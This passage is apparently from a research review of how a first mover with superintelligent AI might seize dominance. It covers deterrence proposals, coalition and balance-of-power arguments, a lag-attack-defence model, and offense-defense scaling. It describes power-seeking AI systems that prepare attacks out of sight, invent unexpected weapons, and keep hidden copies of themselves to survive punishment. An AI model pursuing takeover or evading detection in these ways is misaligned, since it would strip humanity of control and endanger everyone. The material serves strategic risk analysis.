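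Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which distrust leads a country to build superintelligence despite the risk. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders regard the two disasters as equally bad, they will build superintelligence.

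Inspectors would have to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because such a project would need the largest data centres and the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it. They add that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make this harder. Abecassis is less hopeful, because a model trained to program well will probably be good at AI research too. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme of about 40,000 people, and Western governments did not learn its true size until members defected.

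### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, has since proposed almost the reverse. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and try not to fall far behind. Each would also make its AI industry and the rest of its society hard to knock out by hiding and scattering important facilities, keeping spares, and preparing to operate while damaged. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM gets this backwards by making a first strike the policy.

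Mazarr can give up the threat of sabotage because he does not expect a moment when one country could suddenly take over. He thinks superintelligence will come from "a thousand incremental steps", sooner in some fields than in others, and that factories and laboratories will need years to turn its ideas into power. Early in 2026 he saw little sign that either government thought otherwise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to very advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

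Nuclear weapons may already give some countries this kind of resilience. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not give an attacker much confidence of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect them from networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the real attack. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, since the defender could smuggle bombs in or send them by underwater drone. If Fearon is right, a first mover cannot conquer China or the United States whatever its lead in AI, and neither country needs to rule the world to stay independent. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on another country's.

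Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may attack. He also acknowledges that China may feel no urge to attack and be content to let American companies go first, then make better use of what they invent.

Under MAIM, states leave their data centres exposed so that nobody can safely make a bid for dominance, whereas Mazarr's plan would protect them. If AI advances gradually, exposed data centres tempt rivals into needless attacks. But if it advances in a sudden jump, nobody can stop a well-protected project. Governments have to build the data centres before they know which will happen.

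### When attack does not pay

All of these plans concern two great powers watching each other. With more powers, the first mover has more to fear, and some people hope that this alone would keep the peace. A 2026 essay on what security specialists call the "attacker's dilemma" explains when the lattice mentioned earlier, made up of AI systems that all punish aggression, could be stable.

According to the essay, a defender can have the advantage against a long operation, because the attacker has to stay hidden through many stages and the defender may need to notice only one mistake. People who work in security often assume that the attacker has the advantage, as the IRA did when it told Margaret Thatcher that "we have only to be lucky once" after trying to kill her in 1984.

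Suppose an attacker gains G if the attack goes undetected and loses P if it is detected, and that the chance of detection is d. The attacker's average gain is (1 − d)G − dP, which is positive only if d is less than G/(G + P). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the attacker should expect to lose once the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. Defenders can therefore deter an attack even if they would probably fail to detect it. If each stage of an operation carries a 2 per cent risk of discovery, a six-stage plan has a risk of about 11 per cent, which is above that threshold.

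Larger plots are also easier to discover, because any participant can expose the others, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance. Defenders can also keep their abilities secret, so an attacker never knows how much risk it is taking. The essay uses this argument to explain how people can cooperate without an all-powerful ruler to enforce the rules. It concedes that some actors are spiteful, hold old grievances or misjudge their chances, and will attack even when doing so is against their interests. There must then be enough other actors to keep the system going without them.

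Herd, who expects a world of many superintelligence owners to end in a surprise attack, liked the argument but thought it would fail against a superintelligence. The argument depends on the victims surviving the attack, being able to punish the attacker, and being able to watch everywhere an attacker might prepare. A superintelligence could prepare out of sight, as in Herd's earlier story, and invent weapons that nobody was looking for. It would not need human accomplices, so there might be nobody to leak the plan as Snowden leaked the NSA's secrets. It could also survive the punishment if it kept copies of itself where its enemies could not reach them.

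Under the formula, the same penalty of 90 deters an attacker only if the chance of detection is above 99 per cent when the prize is the whole world and worth 10,000 instead of 10. If the attacker expects to survive with everything it cares about, the penalty P is close to zero and only certain detection would deter it.

Herd allowed that the dilemma might hold among less powerful AI systems, but thought that stage would be short. It might last longer if those systems agreed that nobody should build a superintelligence and helped people enforce a ban. The lattice would then serve the same purpose as MAIM, which is to stop a first mover before it has the means to dominate.

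### Coalitions against the leader

Millidge, who gave the earlier reasons for expecting AI developers to stay close together, also explains why a small lead might not grow into domination. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player with more land gets more cities, science and soldiers, and uses them to take more land. A player who gets ahead usually beats the computer but seldom beats other people, because they see what is coming and combine against the leader. Millidge expects competing AI systems to do the same. A leader that could beat any one of its rivals might still be unable to beat several together.

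Suppose a leader with a strength of 40 faces three rivals with 20 each. It could defeat any one of them, but together they have 60. If everyone grows at the same rate, the coalition stays ahead. If the leader doubles in strength every six months and the others only once a year, it overtakes all three combined after seven months. A coalition can therefore contain a first mover without a temporary hegemon, provided the coalition forms quickly or the leader's growth slows.

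Millidge thinks growth will probably slow down, which would leave a small group of AI powers that keep shifting alliances to hold back whichever is strongest. They might eventually agree to divide the available resources in proportion to their strength instead of fighting over them. He has little confidence in these predictions and says it would be foolhardy to be certain.

He also notices, awkwardly for people who work on safety, that the measures that would stop a hostile AI from disabling its competitors, such as better computer security, would also stop a friendly AI from disabling hostile ones. And if a singleton would probably be bad, even a laboratory with no hope of winning the race has a reason to compete, because a close competitor leaves the winner less time to take over. Katzke and Futerman would answer that in a close race nobody can stop to check whether the AI is safe.

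### Whether several powers would be safer

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein think people should hope for several powers. They imagine superintelligent AI systems that pursue their own goals, each with a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Humanity might then get some of what it wants by allying with them, as small countries often do by joining coalitions.

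The example assumes that each system turns out well or badly independently of the others. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 88 per cent. But developers copy each other's methods, and if any flaw in one system is shared by all 20, the chance is still only 10 per cent. One reader of the paper similarly objected that a world with ten systems, exactly one of them friendly, is unlikely.

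A friendly minority may also not help much. The other nine tenths could make a deal that leaves humanity out, much as great powers have divided up small countries. With 20 independent systems, the chance that most are friendly is less than one in a million. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope depends on the hostile majority staying divided and having something to gain from a deal with the friendly few.

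They acknowledge that a long war between AI systems could kill people who had no part in it, and that if such wars are likely enough, a single gamble on one ruler could be safer. By a rough calculation, if several powers run a 1 per cent risk each year of a war that ends humanity, and nothing else goes wrong, people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving about 230 years. At 2 per cent a year, they have the same chance of surviving about 115 years. Over longer periods, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of producing a friendly ruler would be better, as long as that ruler kept the peace.

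When governments control the AI, the example becomes a choice between living under one government picked at random and living among several, some of them decent. Several governments at least leave people somewhere to flee to, and one of Bostrom's worries about a bad singleton was that people would have nowhere to go. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also modeled how the first system's lead affects the number of survivors. In their model, a defender has to make up for its late start.

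### How often rivals have stopped a hegemon

In Millidge's games, every player is trying to win and can talk to all the others at once, but real states have not always united against a leading power in time. Balance-of-power theory holds that they tend to do so. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that hegemony had led to a new balance in every century we can look back on. Much of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler.

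*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight case studies from other places and periods, together covering more than two thousand years. It examines whether states joined forces or built up their own strength against a rising power, and whether this kept that power from dominating them. The companion volume, *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), starts with Assyria between 900 and 600 BCE and also covers ancient Greece, Rome, India and China.

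Wohlforth and colleagues found no general tendency towards a balance of power. Some groups of states stayed divided for centuries, while others ended up under a single power. Qin, for example, had conquered all its rival kingdoms and united China by 221 BCE. Threatened states often tried to resist, but each had reason to leave the effort to others, and they could not always tell which neighbour was the real danger until it was too late. Many also found it hard to copy the reforms that had made the leader strong. A conqueror could weaken resistance further by bribing some states and attacking the others one at a time.

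Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* reviews four books on the subject and reaches much the same conclusion. The evidence contradicts the strong version of the theory. A weaker version, in which states worry about each other's power and sometimes act on that worry, may fit the evidence, but it does not predict whether they will succeed.

Domination did not always last, either. Assyria had been the strongest state in the Middle East for generations when Babylonians and Medes destroyed its capital in 612 BCE. The region then had several powers again, although no ruler had given up power voluntarily.

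Whether a balance of power survived depended a good deal on geography and administration. It was more likely to survive if new powers could join from outside, as Russia and later the United States did in Europe, but in a contest for the whole planet there are no outside powers left to join. It was also more likely to survive if conquerors had trouble governing what they took, because an empire gained little from provinces it could not use. Governors looked after their own interests, and orders took weeks to arrive. Millidge thinks AI systems might be largely free of such problems, since the parts of one system could share the same goals and exchange information far faster than people can talk.

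## Whether a second mover can arrive in time

A rival that is willing to stop a first mover may still act too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who hope for a world of several powers, modeled how late a rival can act and still succeed. The model comes from a 2023 draft that they do not appear to have published in final form. It covers AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the arithmetic would be the same for governments with obedient AI.

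### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Each system first goes through a "takeoff". This begins when the system comes into existence and ends when it is acting freely and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time is how long the takeoff lasts.
- The lag is the time between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
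- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and set up a defence.

Count from the start of the first mover's takeoff. The first mover's attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The second mover starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag plus the takeoff time plus the defence time. The first mover wins if its attack comes first:

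takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack < lag + defence

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 15. With a lag of 10 days, the second mover's defence is ready 25 days after the first mover finishes its takeoff. The attack comes five days later and fails, which leaves two powers. With a lag of 20 days, the defence would be ready on day 35, five days too late, and only one power is left. The second mover can defend itself in time if its lag is at most 15 days, the difference between the attack time and the defence time. If defence takes as long as attack, any lag makes the defence too late.

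In the model, it makes no difference whether a takeoff lasts a week or ten years. In a footnote, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast this with Bostrom's view that the shape of the takeoff matters. Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead. Its AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and then only three more to become a strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has a superintelligence three months before its rival reaches that first point. Bostrom thinks this would be a decisive advantage. In the model it makes no difference, because any finished defence holds against any attacker. Bostrom's view seems more realistic if a far more capable attacker could break a defence that would have stopped an equal.

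Takeoff time also cancels out only if it is the same for both sides. If the second mover's takeoff is 10 days shorter, perhaps because it stole the first mover's methods, a 20-day lag has the effect of a 10-day lag and the second mover survives. If the second mover spends 10 extra days making sure its AI is safe, a 10-day lag has the effect of a 20-day lag and the second mover loses.

A second mover is more likely to arrive in time if its lag is short compared with the time the fighting takes. In one of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the defence would be ready on day 101 and the first mover wins by one day. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, they take 150 and 75 days, and the defence is ready on day 126, with 24 days to spare. If better AI instead cut the original times to 50 and 25 days and the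 lag stayed at 51, the defence would be ready on day 76, which is 26 days too late.

The simple model rests on eight assumptions. There are only two systems, the first can only attack and the second can only defend, both start as soon as they can, and both know which is ahead. An attack succeeds if and only if the rival has not finished its defence. There is a single round, each side decides without knowing what the other has chosen, and the two cannot negotiate a settlement.

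### How likely one winner is

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would last, so the draft shows how to work with guesses. The first mover is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. If both are shorter, the result depends on their sum.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack. This person might assign the following probabilities:

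| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One power |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One power |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One power |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One power |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, so the chance of a single winner is between 0.92 and 1, depending on the last two rows.

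These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast. The result depends almost entirely on the guess that the lag will be longer than the attack (probability 0.91 in the table). The speed of defence hardly affects it. Someone who expected an attack to take a year would get a very different answer from the same lag.

The draft also treats the lag, the attack time and the defence time as bell-shaped distributions. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack of about 6 days and a defence of about 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of about 15 days, an attack of about 30 and a defence of about 3, the chance of a single winner is only 0.3 per cent. The same method can be applied to the earlier example of a 30-day attack and a 15-day defence, using standard deviations of 3 days for the lag and the attack and 1 day for the defence. The chance of a single winner is then about 13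 per cent with a 10-day lag and 87 per cent with a 20-day lag.

### If each side can choose

A first mover that could win might still decide not to attack. The philosophers therefore also consider how likely the first mover thinks it is to succeed, and how much it values winning, failing and leaving its rival alone. If it thinks it has a 92 per cent chance, it should attack unless it would lose at least 11.5 times as much by failing as it would gain by winning, since 0.92 divided by 0.08 is 11.5. Losing a trading partner would probably not be that bad, but nuclear retaliation might be. The draft concludes that a first mover will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The second mover should almost always try to defend itself, even with little chance of finishing in time, because it has so much to lose.

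In a further version, either side can attack, defend or get on with something else. If the second mover attacks while the first is building a defence, the second wins only if

lag + attack < defence

If the second mover starts 10 days after the first and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second mover can attack in time only if the first mover's defence takes more than 40 days. If both prepare attacks, the first mover always strikes first, because attacks take both sides equally long. The second mover then has no defence, because it spent its time preparing an attack.

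Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the second mover to attack only if it is very confident that the first will not. They also expect the first mover to prefer attack to defence, because an attack might win, and a failed attack would leave it in much the same position as a successful defence, facing a hostile rival. So the first mover attacks and the second defends, as in the simple model.

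Doubt about who is ahead makes both sides more cautious. Suppose an actor knows that one side leads by six months but thinks either side is equally likely to be the leader. Even if the leader would be sure to win by attacking, this actor sees only a 50 per cent chance that it is the leader. If it starts an attack and is in fact behind, the leader may destroy it before it can strike.

### Striking before the first mover does

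A temporary hegemon has to defeat the first mover as well as defend itself. The draft gives no condition for a second mover that strikes while the first is still preparing its attack. The condition below is an addition to the model, not a result from the draft.

Let the two sides have different attack times. The second mover's strike has to land before the first mover's:

lag + second mover's attack < first mover's attack

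If both sides need the same time to attack, any lag prevents the second mover from striking first. But if the second mover needs 15 days, the first mover needs 30, and the lag is 10 days, the second mover strikes 25 days after the first mover's takeoff ends, five days before the first mover does. The table gives four cases, counting days from the end of the first mover's takeoff. The first mover attacks on day 30 in all of them.

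| Lag | Second mover's defence is ready | Second mover's attack lands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Day 25 (takes 15 days) | Day 40 (takes 30 days) | Defence succeeds, two powers remain |
| 20 days | Day 35 (takes 15 days) | Day 50 (takes 30 days) | First mover wins |
| 10 days | Day 50 (takes 40 days) | Day 25 (takes 15 days) | Second mover survives only by attacking |
| 20 days | Day 60 (takes 40 days) | Day 35 (takes 15 days) | First mover wins |

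In the third row, the semi-stable case, the second mover cannot protect itself in time but can still destroy the threat, which leaves it as the only power. This usually requires its attack to be faster than its defence. If defence is faster, a second mover with enough time to attack also has enough time to defend itself, and nobody has to rule the world. The exception is a defence that would not last, for example because the first mover could take the rest of the planet's resources and come back stronger.

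The second mover might be faster because it has to disable only the first mover, while the first mover has to disable every rival that could stop it. The second mover could also draw up its plans in advance, as a country does for a war it hopes to avoid. But the first mover has better AI, which should help it plan faster.

The first mover might also hesitate. If both sides need 30 days to attack and the second mover is 10 days behind, it can still strike first when its rival waits more than 10 days. The United States waited throughout its atomic monopoly, though *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* expresses doubt that such restraint would last if the advantage were decisive. However, a first mover may not know that its advantage is decisive, and it would have to risk everything to find out.

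A first mover that secures itself before attacking also delays its attack. In the first two rows of the table, a defence takes 15 days to build. If the first mover builds one before it starts preparing its attack, the attack comes on day 45. The second mover in the second row then has its own defence ready 10 days before the attack and survives.

The takeover might also happen in stages. Suppose the first mover disables some of its rivals on day 30 but needs until day 90 to control the world's industry. A second mover that lags by 10 days and needs 30 days to prepare an attack could strike on day 40, if it was not among the first victims. If it expected to be one of them, it could first finish a defence on day 25, then prepare an attack and strike on day 55. Both dates are well before day 90, but the first mover would spend those weeks seizing factories and computers. If its forces could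 copy themselves quickly, a strike on day 55 might be too weak to matter.

A fast counter-attack leaves little time to find out what the first mover intends. In the third row, the second mover can strike on day 25 only if it starts preparing on day 10, the earliest it can. It has to start by day 15 to have any chance. If the first clear evidence of a bid for domination appears on day 20, the second mover must either attack without that evidence or lose.

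### What the model leaves out

War harms both sides, so they could usually do better by agreeing to its likely result without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein exclude such bargains for two reasons from James Fearon. Each side may have secrets about its strength and an incentive to lie about them, and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain it would gain by breaking. A second mover gets nothing for its concessions if the first mover can accept them and attack anyway. The philosophers allow that large gains from trade might change this. Even a failed bargain might help a second mover, since ten days of talks could delay an attack by that long.

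Secrecy could help either side. The draft suggests keeping each system uncertain about its opponent's abilities, so that a first mover will be less confident of winning. Political scientists often recommend the opposite, because sides that know each other's strength can bargain more easily. The second mover's worst problem would be failing to notice the first mover at all. A government that could strike on day 25 can't use that ability in time if it learns of the contest on day 30. But a second mover could also hide its progress, and a first mover that thought it had no rival might move more slowly.

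Real attacks can also succeed in part. Economists who study conflict often assume that each side's chance of winning depends on its resources. In the simplest version, a first mover three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. The philosophers acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff could then affect the outcome after all, because faster growth makes the same lag a bigger difference in strength. An attack might also leave the loser damaged but able to rebuild, and representing that would require a model with more than one round.

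The simple model has only two actors. The draft later adds more, and the first mover then has to beat every rival's defence. If its attack takes 30 days and each defence takes 15, it would defeat a rival with a 20-day lag but not one with a 10-day lag. It would also have to divide its resources among its targets, which would probably lengthen each attack. None of these versions includes alliances, or a third mover that waits while the other two weaken each other.

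### How far behind the next developer is

Recent AI models give a rough idea of the lag between companies. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses unusual machine-learning problems to estimate how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The best result in August 2025 was 14.5 hours, for OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 22.3 hours in November, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 30.6 in December, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 37.7 in February 2026. The lead changed companies three times in six months, and no leader on this list kept it for more than about three months.

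The estimate ranges from about 22 to 62 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and from about 18 to 54 hours for GPT-5.2, so either model could have been ahead. All three companies are American, and the lag between the United States and China could be longer. That lag would also matter more in a contest between governments.

Release dates don't show what models companies have in private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied confidential data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, compares two unreleased models in METR's graph with public models of the same date. The unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on an index that was rising by 29 points a year, a lead of about three weeks.

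Three weeks is not much, but the figure comes from only two comparisons. dprkay assumes that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, so the comparisons would miss a lead that came from an entirely new model. Unreleased models also make it hard to argue that the pace of progress has not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this, apart from one jump, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He quotes Peter Wildeford, one of the critics of mutual sabotage, who says that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as their customers do. A rival government that bought access to the leader's best public model would still not know what the leader could do with the same model.

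### Whether the lag will last

Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that concern is justified, a follower could narrow the gap by learning how the leader works.

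Faster progress shortens the lag if everyone speeds up together. A follower 15 points behind on some index and gaining 30 points a year is six months behind. If both companies double their pace, the follower covers the same 15 points in three months. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap grows to 45 points after a year, and the follower needs another year and a half to reach the level the leader has reached by then.

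A leader might therefore pull away if its AI kept speeding up its own improvement. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson splits this process into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step but only slightly more confident about the second. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back later. Davidson calls runaway improvement "far from inevitable".

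An economy can also reinforce a lead without any runaway improvement in AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. A leader that uses AI more widely learns from the experience and earns money to build more data centres. Its rival can copy the technology and invest too. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found two main patterns. In some simulations, copying and slow investment shrink the leader's advantage until the two sides converge. In others, the leader's gains compound, and even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance.

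In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop a leader that has already pulled away. If the lead comes from investment and wider use, the follower may be able to delay it or keep it from becoming permanent. Once AI is rapidly improving itself, the follower's efforts usually have little effect. Sytsma's report assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can rely on it, and it covers economic power rather than war.

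### What a six-month lag is worth

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. The usual figure is for success half the time. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time, four months, for METR's plot as it stood before an update in November 2026. If the follower is on the same path as the leader, the ratio between their time horizons is 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time:

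| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |

At the faster pace, a six-month lag therefore means that the leader's AI can complete tasks about three times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's AI succeeds at 27-hour tasks half the time, the follower's succeeds equally often at tasks of about nine and a half hours.

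A threefold difference in time horizon does not always mean the same difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

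The results also come largely from software tasks whose answers are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A government planning a war has to make many judgements that nobody can check until afterwards.

AI may only be able to complete much shorter tasks in practical work inside AI companies than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's method with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated time horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If this gap shortened two developers' time horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them would not change. But Naam also finds that the time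 horizon in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so a six-month lag may mean less than a threefold difference in time horizon in practice.

These figures don't measure military power. An AI that can do tasks three times as long does not give its owner three times as many missiles or factories. Software tests also seldom include opponents who hide, lie and repair what they lose, as wars do. A 50 per cent success rate is useful to a programmer who can try again, but a surprise attack on nuclear forces may allow only one attempt. If such an attack required ten steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, its overall chance would be about one in a thousand. If each step had a 95 per cent chance, the attack would still have about a 40 per cent chance of failing.

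Even a small lead in AI could matter a great deal if it let the leader find one weakness that the follower could neither find nor repair. It could matter very little if both sides had to spend a year building weapons before they could use what their AI had designed. A second mover two months behind has no chance against a cyberattack that takes a week to prepare and disables everything it owns. But if an attack takes 12 months to prepare and a defence takes six, the same second mover has its defence ready four months before the attack.

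## Whether attack beats defence

A second mover has to attack if it cannot finish a defence in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model takes the attack and defence times as given, but both depend on the weapons, and nobody knows which weapons a superintelligence would choose. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, the forum essay that sketched a lattice of AI systems punishing aggression, describes what those weapons would have to be like for pre-emption to be necessary.

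### When somebody has to strike first

The essay starts from Yudkowsky's example, in which microscopic machines multiply unseen and then strike everywhere at once. According to the essay, three properties of these machines make pre-emption necessary.

These weapons are offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with them is easier than defending against them. Nuclear weapons are too, since nobody can stop a large launch. If defensive machines worked as well and were as easy to make, a threatened actor could build those instead of striking first.

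The machines also give the more intelligent side an advantage. The author imagines a drone fight between two AIs, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150. The danger depends on how many more drones the less intelligent AI needs to make the fight even. If twice as many is enough, humanity's greater resources could hold off a more intelligent system for a while. But if it needs a million times as many, even a slightly more intelligent AI is extremely dangerous, whether or not attack is easier than defence.

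Board games offer a little evidence. Researchers who trained AI players for the game Hex found that a player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two thirds of the time. If the same pattern held for larger differences, a player with 99 times its opponent's computing power would win about 99 games in 100. But Hex players take turns and can see the whole board, so neither can win by surprise.

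Finally, the machines are cheap to develop, and their makers can hide the work. Nuclear weapons need scarce uranium and complicated processing, which makes treaties against them easier to enforce. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, no treaty could keep it from spreading.

On this analysis, pre-emption is therefore necessary if some form of conflict favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and an actor can prepare for it with few resources or without being noticed.

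If every route favoured the defender and the side with more resources, many reasonably well-behaved AI systems could together hold off the most powerful one, provided its lead was fairly small and they refused to join it. That system could still use its greater intelligence to make money and design better products for months or years until it also had the most resources, and then attack, though its rivals would have that long to notice.

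If the dangerous routes to domination were all expensive and hard to hide, governments could ban them and enforce the ban. But they would have to guess which weapons the next generation of AI will make possible, and ban those before anyone can build them.

### The weakest front

The essay's author thinks the conditions for pre-emption probably hold, because an attacker can choose how to attack. A defender has to be ready for cyberattacks, drones, germs, manipulation and methods nobody has thought of yet. If any of these favours the attacker, the attacker will use it.

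If a defender has a 95 per cent chance of holding each of 20 independent fronts, its chance of holding all of them is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of holding all 20, it would need a 99.7 per cent chance on each.

However, real fronts are not independent, because better surveillance or a better AI helps against several kinds of attack at once. If the 20 fronts fall into four groups of five, and each group holds or fails together, the chance of holding all 20 rises to 81 per cent.

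The attacker also has to know which front is weak. If it picks at random and can try only one front before the defender discovers it, it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, rising to 14 per cent with three attempts. Secrecy about defences therefore matters a good deal, as it does in the attacker's dilemma, though a very capable AI might find the weak front by studying the defender beforehand.

Winning on one front may not win the war. A reader of the essay pointed out that Russia could choose any method of attacking Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but a victory at sea would not by itself have won the war on land. If an attacker has to break through on at least three of the 20 independent fronts rather than just one, its chance of success falls from 64 per cent to about 8 per cent.

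The essay gives two reasons why history may be misleading. First, states seldom try to annihilate each other. Russia, for example, could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim. Second, people may mainly remember the conflicts in which neither side had a great advantage, because the others ended quickly or never started. The historical cases are still relevant to a bid for domination. A first mover that wants to rule the world has to keep some of it intact, as Russia had to with Ukraine.

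New technology can also change which side has the advantage. Cannons dominated naval warfare until ironclad ships appeared, and submarines preyed on merchant ships until navies organised convoys. The author expects each generation of AI to make new weapons possible, which could shift the advantage again. If each generation had a 10 per cent chance of producing a cheap weapon that favours attack, the chance of at least one such weapon within ten generations would be 65 per cent. A superintelligence might also work out a series of weapons and countermeasures in advance and build only the last and best.

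### How the balance shifts as both sides build more

The same weapons can favour attack when there are few of them and defence when there are many. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and study it with a "contest success function", which gives an attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by the two sides.

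One model of a ground invasion has a front with ten points. The attacker does not reveal where it will strike, so the defender spreads its army evenly across the points. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through, and neither side can usefully place more than one unit of force at any point.

If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses two tenths in the fighting and gets the other eight tenths through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker would need to send more than one unit to a single point to get anything through, but only one unit fits.

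Another model covers software flaws that an attacker can exploit because the people responsible for the software do not know about them. A program has N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are each the number of flaws that side finds, up to N, and each side's finds are random. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker is left with, on average,

A × (N − D) / N

flaws to exploit. The table gives the results of both models when the two sides invest equally and the program has ten flaws.

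| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit gaps that the defender has not covered. With enough investment, the defender covers every gap, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation. They give examples from the Second World War. France had not extended the fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so Germany went round it. Before the Normandy invasion, the Allies kept the Germans guessing about the landing site, so German forces had to spread out. With much larger armies on both sides, the Germans might have held every plausible beach.

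Saturation could protect a second mover that is far behind. In the invasion model, a defender with five units stops an attacker of any size, because the attacker cannot bring its extra forces to bear at one point. A second mover would then only need to reach five units before the attack, however fast its rival grew. But the model has only one round of fighting. An attacker that could replace its losses with self-replicating factories might send wave after wave until the defence wore out.

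The software model also assumes that both sides can find the same flaws. If the first mover's AI can find 12 flaws and the second mover's can find only 10, the second mover will miss two of them however much it spends.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. First, a defender that fully covers a point can hold it. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, until the defender has invested that much, the attacker can find a gap at some point. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

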